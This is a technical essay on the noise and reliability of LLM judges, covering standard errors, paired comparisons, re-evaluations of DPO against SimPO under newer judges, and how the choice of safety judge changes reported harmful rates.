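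Haiku's consistency may be partly an artefact of caching, in which a server returns a stored reply instead of running the model again. Ayyagari didn't disable caching, so all the rates could be too low. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, and a larger one might have made it more or less stable.

The flips had little effect on the broad rankings. No judge changed its top model between runs, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Models with similar scores did change places. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had average win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% with Gemini as the judge, and their order reversed in four of the ten runs. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs.

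### The standard error of a win rate

The standard error measures how far a win rate typically falls from the one that an unlimited number of prompts would give. For a win rate p on n prompts:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A win rate of 22% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a standard error of √(0.22 × 0.78 / 805) = 0.0146, or about 1.5 points. The difference between two such independent results has a standard error of √(1.46² + 1.46²) = 2.1 points. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about four points. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, it must be about five points. A reader who sees 22% in one paper and 25% in another therefore can't rule out chance, even if the judge configurations were identical.

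With one answer and one verdict per prompt, the formula covers all three kinds of noise, since each contributes to the variation in the verdicts. It overstates the error somewhat when the judge returns probabilities instead of wins and losses. It can understate the error when prompts come in related groups, such as an MT-Bench question and its follow-up. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage.

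Judge noise is a small part of the total standard error. Two runs with Gemini as the judge disagreed on 5.3% of verdicts on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts. At that rate, judge noise alone gives a standard error of at most √(0.053 / 2 / 805), or 0.6 points. At a win rate of 22%, a perfectly consistent judge would reduce the total standard error only from 1.5 to 1.3 points.

Ayyagari reached a similar conclusion by repeatedly drawing a random set of prompts from the benchmark, then drawing one of the ten verdicts on each prompt. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard were too close to separate. Averaging the ten verdicts on each prompt, which removes most of the judge noise, still left six. Across seven combinations of judge and benchmark, judge noise never added more than one such pair. This number depends on how close the ten models are,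 so it would differ for another set.

Ayyagari's test kept the answers fixed, so it did not measure how much a model's answers vary between runs. In safety tests, a model may refuse a request on one run and comply on another. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that its index of how consistently models refuse or comply fell from 0.951 at temperature 0 to 0.896 at temperature 1.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, estimated several sources of variation together. Five models each wrote ten answers to MT-Bench's 80 questions, and the same five models judged all the answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, which ranked last, the variance was 1.53 between questions and 0.27 between answers, with a remainder of 1.49 that includes judge noise. These figures allow a team to compare ways of spending a larger budget:

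| Design | Standard error on the 10-point scale |
|---|---|
| 80 questions, one answer each | √((1.53 + 0.27 + 1.49) / 80) = 0.20 |
| 80 questions, ten answers each | √(1.53 / 80 + (0.27 + 1.49) / 800) = 0.15 |
| 800 questions, one answer each | √((1.53 + 0.27 + 1.49) / 800) = 0.06 |

The second figure is a best case, because the remainder also includes consistent effects of particular questions on a judge's scores. Adding more answers to the same questions doesn't average these effects out. Adding new questions helps more because it reduces every kind of noise. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated variance between answers was zero.

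### Comparing two methods prompt by prompt

If two methods answer the same prompts, some prompt noise cancels out. A prompt on which the baseline model wrote an excellent answer is hard for both methods, so it lowers both win rates but gives little evidence about which method is better. A paired comparison uses this by measuring the difference between the methods on each prompt.

Suppose method X wins on 177 of 805 prompts (22%) and method Y on 201 (25%), with the same judge and no ties:

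| | Y beats the baseline | Y loses |
|---|---|---|
| X beats the baseline | 117 | 60 |
| X loses | 84 | 544 |

The methods had the same result on 661 prompts, which don't favour either one. Only the other 144 tell them apart. If b is the number of prompts that only X won and c the number that only Y won:

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(144 − 0.7) / 805 = 1.5 points

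When the results are paired by prompt, the 3.0-point gap is 2.0 standard errors, just enough for significance. Treating the win rates as independent gave a standard error of 2.1 points and no significant difference. If the judge returns probabilities, the team can calculate the paired standard error by subtracting one method's probability from the other's on each prompt, then dividing the standard deviation of these differences by √805.

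To do this calculation, readers need the verdict on each prompt, not just the two win rates. The standard error would be 0.6 points if Y had won every prompt that X won and 24 more, but 2.4 points if the two methods had never won the same prompt. This is one reason for papers to release their per-prompt verdicts.

The paired error of 1.5 points in this example is about the same as the error of one method's own win rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this rule of thumb works well across many benchmarks and pairs of models. The data come from tests whose questions have correct answers, so the rule might not hold as well for judged benchmarks. A reader without item-level verdicts could still use the rule as a rough guide when one paper tests both methods with the same judge.

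Wang found that once a comparison is paired, answer noise usually exceeds the remaining prompt noise. In one example, he compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, much as preference-training methods start from the same SFT model. On 500 programming tasks, the standard error from the remaining prompt noise was about a sixth of that from answer noise. Averaging results over five successive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Extra answers may therefore help a lot in comparing two similar models, although they did little for the precision of Qwen's own MT-Bench score. For such comparisons, judging a new answer each time is better than judging the same answer repeatedly, because it averages out answer noise as well as judge noise.

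Even a statistically significant paired result applies only to the two models compared. If the team trained only one model with each method, another training run with a different random seed might produce a better or worse model. Testing the same models on more prompts can't measure that variation.

### Errors that repeated calls don't remove

Averaging ten verdicts per prompt reduces the standard error from judge noise by a factor of √10, for example from 0.6 points to 0.2. It doesn't reduce a systematic error, such as a preference for one method's style, because all ten verdicts share it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction: more items, prompt wordings and repeated calls reduce random variation, but the effects of the chosen model, temperature and scoring method remain unless a team also averages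 over several of those.

A judge can be repeatable and still be wrong. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same number of requirements. They showed each pair in both orders, using a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed. In 58 of the 60 pairs, the judge chose the same position both times. Repeating the calls in one order would have given the same winner each time, so the position bias showed up only when the answers were swapped.

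Differences between judges can also be much larger than the noise within one judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared the two on the same items. When one judge scored an item ten times, the standard deviation averaged 0.04 to 0.05, depending on the measure. Across three judges, it was 0.10 to 0.22.

In the MT-Bench data from Zhu and colleagues, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a single model's score when one judge scored one answer per question. Some of this variance cancels when the same judge scores every model, but the rest can still change the ranking. Depending on the judge, Gemini, Claude or GPT came first, and Qwen tied for first when it judged itself.

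Zhu and colleagues propose rotating through several judges, with each scoring an equal share of the answers. With five calls per question, rotation produced a different winner from the full panel of five judges in 20% of their simulations, compared with 51% when one randomly chosen judge made all the calls. The two methods cost the same if the judges are similarly priced. However, Zhu and colleagues treat the panel's average as the correct score, so rotation can't correct errors that all five judges share.

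## Do comparisons of preference-training methods survive a change of judge?

DPO and SimPO learn from the same pairs of better and worse answers but reward the model differently. DPO rewards the model for making the better answer more likely, and the worse one less likely, than they were under the SFT model, so it needs a frozen copy of that model during training. SimPO drops the frozen copy. It uses the average log probability per token as the reward, which keeps an answer's length from dominating, and it asks for the better answer's reward to exceed the worse one's by a margin γ. Training minimises these losses:

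DPO loss = −log σ(β × log[p(better) / p_SFT(better)] − β × log[p(worse) / p_SFT(worse)])

SimPO loss = −log σ(β × log p(better) / length of better − β × log p(worse) / length of worse − γ)

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, p_SFT is the probability that the SFT model assigns to the same answer, β is a scaling constant, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

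Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight rival methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using three benchmarks that were already in wide use: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v0.1 and MT-Bench. They tested each model in two settings. In the "Base" setting they trained the SFT model themselves on public data, and in the "Instruct" setting they started from the developer's own instruction-tuned model. They encouraged others to adopt the same settings, and later papers have largely done so, which is why those papers tend to report the same three benchmarks. They also released the trained models, so other teams can score them with a different judge.

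### Two judges in one paper

The SimPO paper itself contains a small test of this kind, because Meng and colleagues had both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 score MT-Bench. These are the results for Mistral-Base:

| Method | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.8 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| RRHF | 5.4 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| CPO | 5.4 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| KTO | 5.4 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| IPO | 5.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
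| ORPO | 5.8 | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 5.8 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| DPO | 5.9 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| R-DPO | 5.9 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| SimPO | 6.0 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

GPT-4 scores every model 1.3 to 1.7 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo does, while the nine preference-trained models differ by at most 0.7 points under either judge. If one paper reported a method's score from GPT-4 and another reported a rival's score from GPT-4 Turbo, the first method would look better regardless of which two methods were compared.

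GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo agree on the broad order. Of the 36 pairs of preference-trained models, 24 are in the same order under both judges, three are in opposite orders, and nine are tied under at least one judge. But all three reversals are near the top of the ranking, where they can change which method a paper reports as best. SimPO leads under GPT-4 Turbo but trails SLiC-HF and R-DPO under GPT-4.

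SimPO is first or tied for first in all four settings with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and in none with GPT-4. On Llama-3-Instruct, it scores 0.1 points above the starting model with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.1 below it with GPT-4. Differences this small are probably noise. Meng and colleagues warn that MT-Bench separates the methods poorly, and the standard error of a single MT-Bench score was about 0.2 in the data from Zhu and colleagues. In the two Base settings, however, every preference-training method beats the SFT model with both judges.

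### An SFT model that went from last to first

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, found a result that appears to contradict even this claim. They had developed a variant of DPO and considered testing it on Arena-Hard, but OpenAI had retired the original judge, gpt-4-1106-preview. They therefore tried out gpt-4.1 on the Llama-3-Base models from the SimPO paper. The table sets their scores beside the ones that Meng and colleagues published:

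| Model | GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | gpt-4.1 (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.3 | 26.4 | +23.1 |
| CPO | 5.8 | 22.4 | +16.6 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | −3.3 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | +0.4 |
| R-DPO | 17.2 | 14.5 | −2.7 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 13.4 | −4.4 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 12.4 | +1.6 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0 | 7.7 | +1.7 |

The SFT model went from last place to first. Taken at face value, the new scores mean that all eight methods made the model worse. Sampling noise can't explain this, since the 95% intervals extend only about two points either way. The SFT model also came first on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, with o3-mini as the baseline. It scored 9.2, CPO 7.4 and the rest between 0.5 and 2.3.

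Qu and colleagues concluded that scores from the updated set-ups may not be directly comparable with scores from the original ones. They left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation and gave no Arena-Hard score for LSC-DPO itself.

The changes in score are oddly uneven, so the judge may not account for all of them. Seven of the nine models moved by less than five points. Among those seven, SimPO is still first, SLiC-HF is still last, and 17 of the 21 pairs keep their order. Nearly all the change comes from the SFT model and CPO, and it is hard to think of a bias in the judge that would favour only these two. In the original run, the SFT model wrote the shortest Arena-Hard answers of the nine (437 tokens on average) and CPO the longest (800), so a length bias doesn't explain it. CPO's loss resembles SFT in including a term that imitates the better answers, but the losses of ORPO and SLiC-HF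 also include such a term, and those two models hardly moved.

CPO's jump may also be smaller than it looks. The main table of the SimPO paper gives CPO 5.8 on Arena-Hard, and the appendix gives 11.6. The AlpacaEval 2 scores of CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF also switch places between the two tables, so at least one has its rows mixed up. If 11.6 is right, CPO rose by 10.8 points.

The best evidence against blaming the judge alone comes from another team that used the same judge. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, had GPT-4.1 score the released models on Arena-Hard v0.1 eight months earlier. Their SFT model scored 3.9. A second column, which appears to count ties as half a win, gives 7.8. Both figures are much closer to the original 3.3 than to 26.4. (CPO scored 12.8 or 24.0 depending on the column, so its case remains open.)

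If GPT-4.1 had a strong liking for the SFT model's answers, it should have shown up in both papers. Something else probably differed, and there are several candidates:

- The SFT row may belong to another model. Qu and colleagues trained SFT models of their own and don't say outright which one they scored here. A score of 26.4 would be remarkable for any model of this kind, given that Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B got 22.3 from the original judge.
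- The chat template may differ. This is the set of markers that show a model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins, and a model can write much worse answers with the wrong one.
- The generation settings may differ, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer.
- The scoring software or the judge's prompt may differ.

Qu and colleagues also ran the released SimPO checkpoints on tests with answer keys and describe the results as highly similar, so the weights were probably intact. But such tests usually depend less on the chat template and sampling than open-ended answers do. If both teams kept their answers, someone could have GPT-4.1 score the two sets together before OpenAI shuts it down in January 2027. That would show whether the difference comes from the answers or the scoring.

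The judge behind the main results for LSC-DPO is also uncertain. Qu and colleagues say they followed AlpacaEval 2's official settings but don't name the judge. The official judge is the GPT-4 Turbo snapshot whose retirement kept them from using Arena-Hard. They may have run AlpacaEval 2 before the shutdown or used a substitute. Their scores look more like the old judge's. Their DPO-trained Llama model has a length-controlled win rate of 19.2%, compared with 18.2% in the SimPO paper and 9.4% in the paper that used GPT-4.1. This is only weak evidence, because they trained their own models.

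The uncertainty matters a great deal when comparing LSC-DPO's 22.7% with results from elsewhere, but it matters little for the comparison within the paper, where one evaluation pipeline scored every method.

### The released models under GPT-4.1

Pang and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 to save money and used it for all three benchmarks. Their results for the Mistral-Base models are a useful test because the ranking largely held on one benchmark and fell apart on another:

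| Model | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 16.6 | 11.2 | 21.5 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 10.4 | 10.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| R-DPO | 8.0 | 9.7 | 17.4 | 6.0 |
| IPO | 7.5 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 5.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 7.3 | 6.0 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| ORPO | 7.0 | 2.8 | 14.7 | 4.4 |
| CPO | 6.9 | 4.6 | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| KTO | 5.6 | 5.0 | 13.1 | 5.0 |
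| SFT only | 1.3 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 2.4 |

(The AlpacaEval 2 columns show length-controlled win rates.)

On Arena-Hard, the top five models stay in the same order, although SimPO's lead over DPO shrinks from 6.2 points to 1.2. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO drops from first to seventh of the eight preference-trained models.

That drop is less dramatic than it sounds, because much of the new order could be chance. The eight models were spread over 11.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but they are within two points of each other with GPT-4.1, and a win rate of 5% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points. SimPO still comes first by raw win rate, with 5.5% against DPO's 4.7%, a difference of six prompts. The clearest finding is that GPT-4.1, used in this way, hardly separates the methods.

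Pang and colleagues seem to have changed the aggregation rule as well as the judge. Every raw win rate they report for these models corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 805, such as 82 for the Llama SFT model and 135 for the Llama DPO model. The standard AlpacaEval 2 judge returns probabilities, which would rarely add up to a whole number, so the team seems to have counted verdicts instead of summing probabilities.

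They also generated new answers. Meng and colleagues had sampled their AlpacaEval 2 answers at a temperature of 0.7 for Mistral-Base and 0.9 for Llama 3, so a second run would produce different text even with the same settings.

At least one model's answers may have been faulty. The ORPO-trained Mistral model scored 2.7 on MT-Bench, while the SFT model scored 4.5. Both judges in the SimPO paper had scored ORPO a full point above SFT. A wrong chat template could cause such a low score, although the scores alone can't confirm that it did.

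For Llama-3-Base, SimPO's clear win on Arena-Hard became a three-way tie, with IPO at 20.6, DPO at 20.4 and SimPO at 20.2. However, the column that appears to count ties as half a win closely matches the original order. With the SimPO paper's appendix scores, 33 of the 36 pairs of models keep their order, two are tied, and only DPO and R-DPO change places. The SFT model is far behind the rest in both columns.

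The ranking also held for Llama-3-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4.1 gave DPO 19.5% and SimPO 24.7%, about half of the 40.3% and 44.7% in the SimPO paper, but the gap between them barely changed. (The SimPO project released a second version of these models, with original scores of 48.2% and 53.7%. The gap is similar for those.)

### GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as judges

In *Triple Preference Optimization*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) scored the second version of the Llama-3-Instruct models on Arena-Hard, replacing GPT-4 Turbo as the judge with GPT-4o, which they considered cheaper and more reliable. With GPT-4 Turbo, IPO and SimPO had led with 36.6 and 36.5, followed by DPO with 35.2. With GPT-4o, DPO led with 40.9, IPO had 40.1, and SimPO fell to fourth of the seven models with 35.1. SimPO went from 1.3 points ahead of DPO to 5.8 points behind. The 95% intervals are roughly two points either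 way, so sampling noise would not normally produce a swing of seven points.

To check its choice of judge, the team had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o judge the same set of answers, then asked three volunteer researchers to assess the verdicts on 100 selected samples. The volunteers agreed more often with GPT-4o. Many papers do less when they switch judges, but the sample is small: if a judge is wrong on 20% of items, 100 samples give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of four percentage points. All the answers also came from a model trained with TPO, the team's own method. The check therefore can't show whether GPT-4o is equally accurate on answers from models trained with DPO or SimPO, which a comparison of the methods depends on.

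Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, used two judges on AlpacaEval 2. They had limited time and a limited API quota, so they ran only part of their experiments with GPT-4 Turbo and the rest with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Their method, UIDPO, rewards text that spreads its information evenly. They compared it with a SimPO model that they had retrained from the published settings:

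| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct, before training | 26.0 | 45.8 |
| SimPO, retrained | 51.9 | 60.8 |
| UIDPO | 49.0 | 63.2 |

SimPO scores higher with one judge and UIDPO with the other. Li and Xu estimate the error in training and scoring at about 2.5 points either way and reasonably describe the two methods as comparable. Both judges give higher scores after preference training, but the size of the gain differs. SimPO gains 25.9 points over the starting model with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 15.0 with Llama 3.3.

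### What happened to SimPO's lead over DPO

The claim that SimPO beats DPO is the one that these re-evaluations test most often. The SimPO paper's abstract puts the advantage at up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Here are the leads in the original paper and under newer judges, with a minus sign where DPO is ahead:

| Models and benchmark | New judge | Original lead | New lead |
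|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base, Arena-Hard | GPT-4.1 (Qu and colleagues) | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3-Base, Arena-Hard | GPT-4.1 (Pang and colleagues) | 7.5 | −0.2 |
| Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | GPT-4.1 (Pang and colleagues) | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct (second version), Arena-Hard | GPT-4o (Saeidi and colleagues) | 1.3 | −5.8 |
| Llama-3-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4.1 (Pang and colleagues) | 3.8 | −2.6 |
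| Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4.1 (Pang and colleagues) | 6.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4.1 (Pang and colleagues) | 4.4 | 5.2 |

SimPO's lead shrank in six of the seven comparisons and turned into a deficit in four. Five of the seven come from one team, so they are not independent, and that team's possible problems with generation would affect all five. SimPO also does better in the team's second Arena-Hard column, leading by 1.3 points on Llama-3-Base and 4.5 on Mistral-Base. Still, three teams found a smaller lead or none on Arena-Hard.

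The lead could have shrunk even if no judge was biased. Meng and colleagues tuned every method and reported its best result. They tried 12 combinations of SimPO's two settings but only three values of DPO's single setting, and four learning rates for each method. If they picked the winners by benchmark score, the best of many attempts was probably partly due to luck with that judge and those answers. That luck doesn't carry over when another team generates new answers and scores them with another judge.

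Small changes in training can also matter as much as a change of judge. When Saeidi and colleagues processed the same training batch in larger portions on each GPU, TPO's Arena-Hard score fell by 1.2 to 1.6 points. TPO's best score was only 1.5 points above DPO's.

### One benchmark name, several judges

The papers above all report results on the same benchmarks, but they no longer share a judge:

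| Paper | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | |
| Saeidi and colleagues (2024) | Not used | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Reliability and cost |
| Pang and colleagues (February 2026) | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | Cost |
| Li and Xu (October 2026) | GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Time and API quota |
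| Qu and colleagues (October 2026) | Not named | GPT-4.1, only for the released models | Not named | Retirement of the old judge |

The first switch came while the original judge was still available, so retirement is not the only cause. Researchers also wanted something cheaper.

Changing the judge can change scores by a large amount. On Arena-Hard v0.1, Llama-3-Instruct trained with SimPO scores 36.5 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 35.1 with GPT-4o and 66.6 with Llama 3.3 70B. The last score is for a retrained copy, but retraining is unlikely to explain a rise of 30 points, since that copy scored 1.8 points lower than the original model on AlpacaEval 2 with the original judge. The starting model, which nobody retrained, also rose, from 22.3 with GPT-4 Turbo to 40.8 with Llama 3.3. Its score of 40.8, before any preference training, is higher than the score of every Llama-3-Instruct model in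 the SimPO paper, which used the original judge.

### Copied baseline scores

These differences are most harmful when a paper copies the scores for competing methods from an earlier paper. *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (Jang, 2024) did this openly, marking the copied scores with an asterisk. It took the AlpacaEval 2 scores for ORPO and KTO from the SimPO paper. For DPO and SimPO, Jang trained new models but used the published score whenever the new model scored lower.

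This rule favors the rivals, since each gets the better of two results. Copying was also reasonably safe at the time, because both papers date from 2024 and the benchmark's standard judge was a dated snapshot that was still available. But copying meant that some very close comparisons relied on numbers from different papers. On Mistral-Base, MIPO's length-controlled win rate is 22.0% and the copied score for SimPO is 21.4%. SimPO leads on raw win rate, 20.8% to 17.5%.

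For MT-Bench, Jang generated new answers from the released models and had GPT-4 score them:

| Model | Published score | Jang's score | MIPO in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, DPO | 7.3 | 7.01 | 7.12 |
| Mistral-Base, SimPO | 7.3 | 7.05 | 7.12 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, DPO | 8.0 | 7.79 | 7.92 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO | 8.0 | 7.72 | 7.92 |

All four models scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than in the SimPO paper. Both papers call the judge "GPT-4" without a date, so readers can't tell whether the version changed or whether the new answers were slightly worse. MIPO beats both rivals in this run, but it would have lost to both if Jang had copied the published scores here too.

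Copying a baseline's published score can also exaggerate a new method's lead. With GPT-4o as the judge, Saeidi and colleagues measured 42.4 for TPO and 40.9 for DPO, a lead of 1.5 points. If they had copied DPO's published score of 35.2, which was judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the lead would have been 7.2 points.

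## Do safety results survive a change of judge?

Safety papers usually report the share of answers that a judge flags as harmful. That share depends on how bad an answer must be before the judge flags it, and a new judge may have a different threshold. Large differences between models within one study usually survive a change of judge, but small differences and absolute rates often don't.

### Different thresholds for harm

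Some safety judges check whether the model complied with a harmful request, while others check whether the text falls into a category on a list. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) had seven judges, including both kinds, classify the same answers. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two kinds of judge disagreed systematically.

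Two judges can also apply the same rubric differently. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored one defended model's answers to three sets of adversarial prompts. GPT-4o mini found failure rates of 0%, 0% and 2%, while Sonnet found 4%, 5% and 7%, mainly because Sonnet sometimes counted refusals as failures if they contained some information about the topic. The defence looks strong with either judge, but it would beat a rival with a published failure rate of 3% only on GPT-4o mini's figures.

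When the judge gives a numerical score, researchers choose the cut-off themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used GPT-4o to score alignment from 0 to 100 and counted answers below 30 as misaligned. The team then applied other cut-offs to the saved scores from 75 training runs. Between two phases of training, misalignment fell by an average of 1.6 points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40. The size of the effect therefore depended heavily on the cut-off, but misalignment fell in at least 96% of runs at every cut-off.

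The wording of the judge's prompt can move the threshold even if the definition of harm stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with one shared definition and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same answers with each one. Six models had written the answers in response to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark.

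| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with all 12 prompts, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for the lowest. The middle of the ranking was less stable. GLM-5 looked less safe than Sonnet with one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and safer with another (15.0% against 16.8%). Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which prompt was most accurate.

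Most of the variation came from requests involving copyright, which make up a quarter of the benchmark. The harmful rate on these varied by 39.6 points between prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful is open to interpretation, so small differences in wording can change the verdict.

Deliberately changing the definition of safety in a judge's prompt may have less effect. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that the judges rarely changed their evaluations when the definition in the prompt conflicted with the standard of safety they already applied. A team therefore can't assume that a new judge will reproduce an old paper's threshold just because its prompt contains that paper's definition.

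### A true rate of 1%

False positives matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are harmful and the judge catches 90 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless answers, which is 198. The reported rate is 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers are harmless.

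At such low rates, specificity affects the result far more than sensitivity. If sensitivity dropped from 0.90 to 0.50, the judge would miss another 40 harmful answers and the reported rate would fall by only 0.4 points. If specificity rose from 0.98 to 0.99, the rate would fall by a full point. This table shows what two judges with a sensitivity of 0.90 would report:

| True rate | Specificity 0.98 | Specificity 0.99 |
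|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

A training method that halves the true rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the first judge's figure by only 15%. If the judges in two papers differ by one percentage point in specificity, the papers can rank their models wrongly, with a reported rate of 2.4% for the safer model and 1.9% for the other.

Even a very good judge can overstate the rate of misalignment when misalignment is rare. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) checked Claude Opus 4.8 against human labels on 320 answers and found a sensitivity of 0.851 and a specificity of 0.989. In that sample, 93% of the answers it flagged were misaligned. If only 1% of answers were misaligned and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag 1.9% of answers, and only 44% of those flags would be correct.

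High overall agreement between two judges can also hide disagreement about which answers are unsafe. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge based on DeepSeek agreed on 90% of 400 answers from a model trained to resist adversarial prompts. Llama Guard flagged 62 answers and the DeepSeek judge flagged 49, but they had only 36 in common. Most of the agreement came from the 325 answers that both judges cleared.

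A judge that misses harmful answers can make the reported rate of harm much too low. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which compares DPO with a staged alternative, checked GPT-4o mini's judgments against human labels and found 93% agreement. Human labels contradicted the judge on one of the 100 answers it had flagged as harmful and 13 of the 100 it had cleared. If the same shares held on a benchmark where the judge flagged 10% of answers, the true rate would be 0.99 × 10% + 0.13 × 90% = 21.6%, more than double the reported one. The gap is probably smaller for well-trained models, because the sample also included answers from models without safety training.

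Some tests collect many answers to each prompt and count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of them, which can multiply false positives. If its errors were independent, a judge with a specificity of 0.98 would flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 64% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 chances per prompt and its rival had one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but even a perfect judge would not have made them comparable, because they measured different things.

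### The same answers with several safety judges

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight safety judges on 100 answers, half of which people had labelled harmful. Another model then rewrote the answers as stories. Human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels, so a perfect judge would have flagged 50% both times. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates in the paper.

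| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Total flagged, original | Total flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 22% | 55% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 30% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 54% | 58% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 55% | 47% |

For the original answers, three judges' rates were nearly the same, and ShieldGemma's was little more than half as high. Changing the style lowered the HarmBench judge's rate by 16 points, although the answers were just as harmful. A training method that made answers more narrative could therefore look much safer with that judge. With Llama Guard 3 it would look slightly less safe, though a difference of four answers out of 100 is weak evidence of a rise.

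Apologies are a more likely problem in practice, because safety training often teaches models to apologise when they refuse. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges and found that apologetic language alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Combining several judges reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

In the largest comparison, *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) scored about 5.3 million answers from 25 models with both the HarmBench judge and StrongREJECT, which defines a successful attack more strictly. StrongREJECT gave lower attack success rates, as expected. But the gap varied, reaching 24 points for some models and 25 for some attack methods, so a change of judge could reorder models, defences or attacks. The researchers had left out HarmBench's copyright requests, so these can't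 explain the disagreement.

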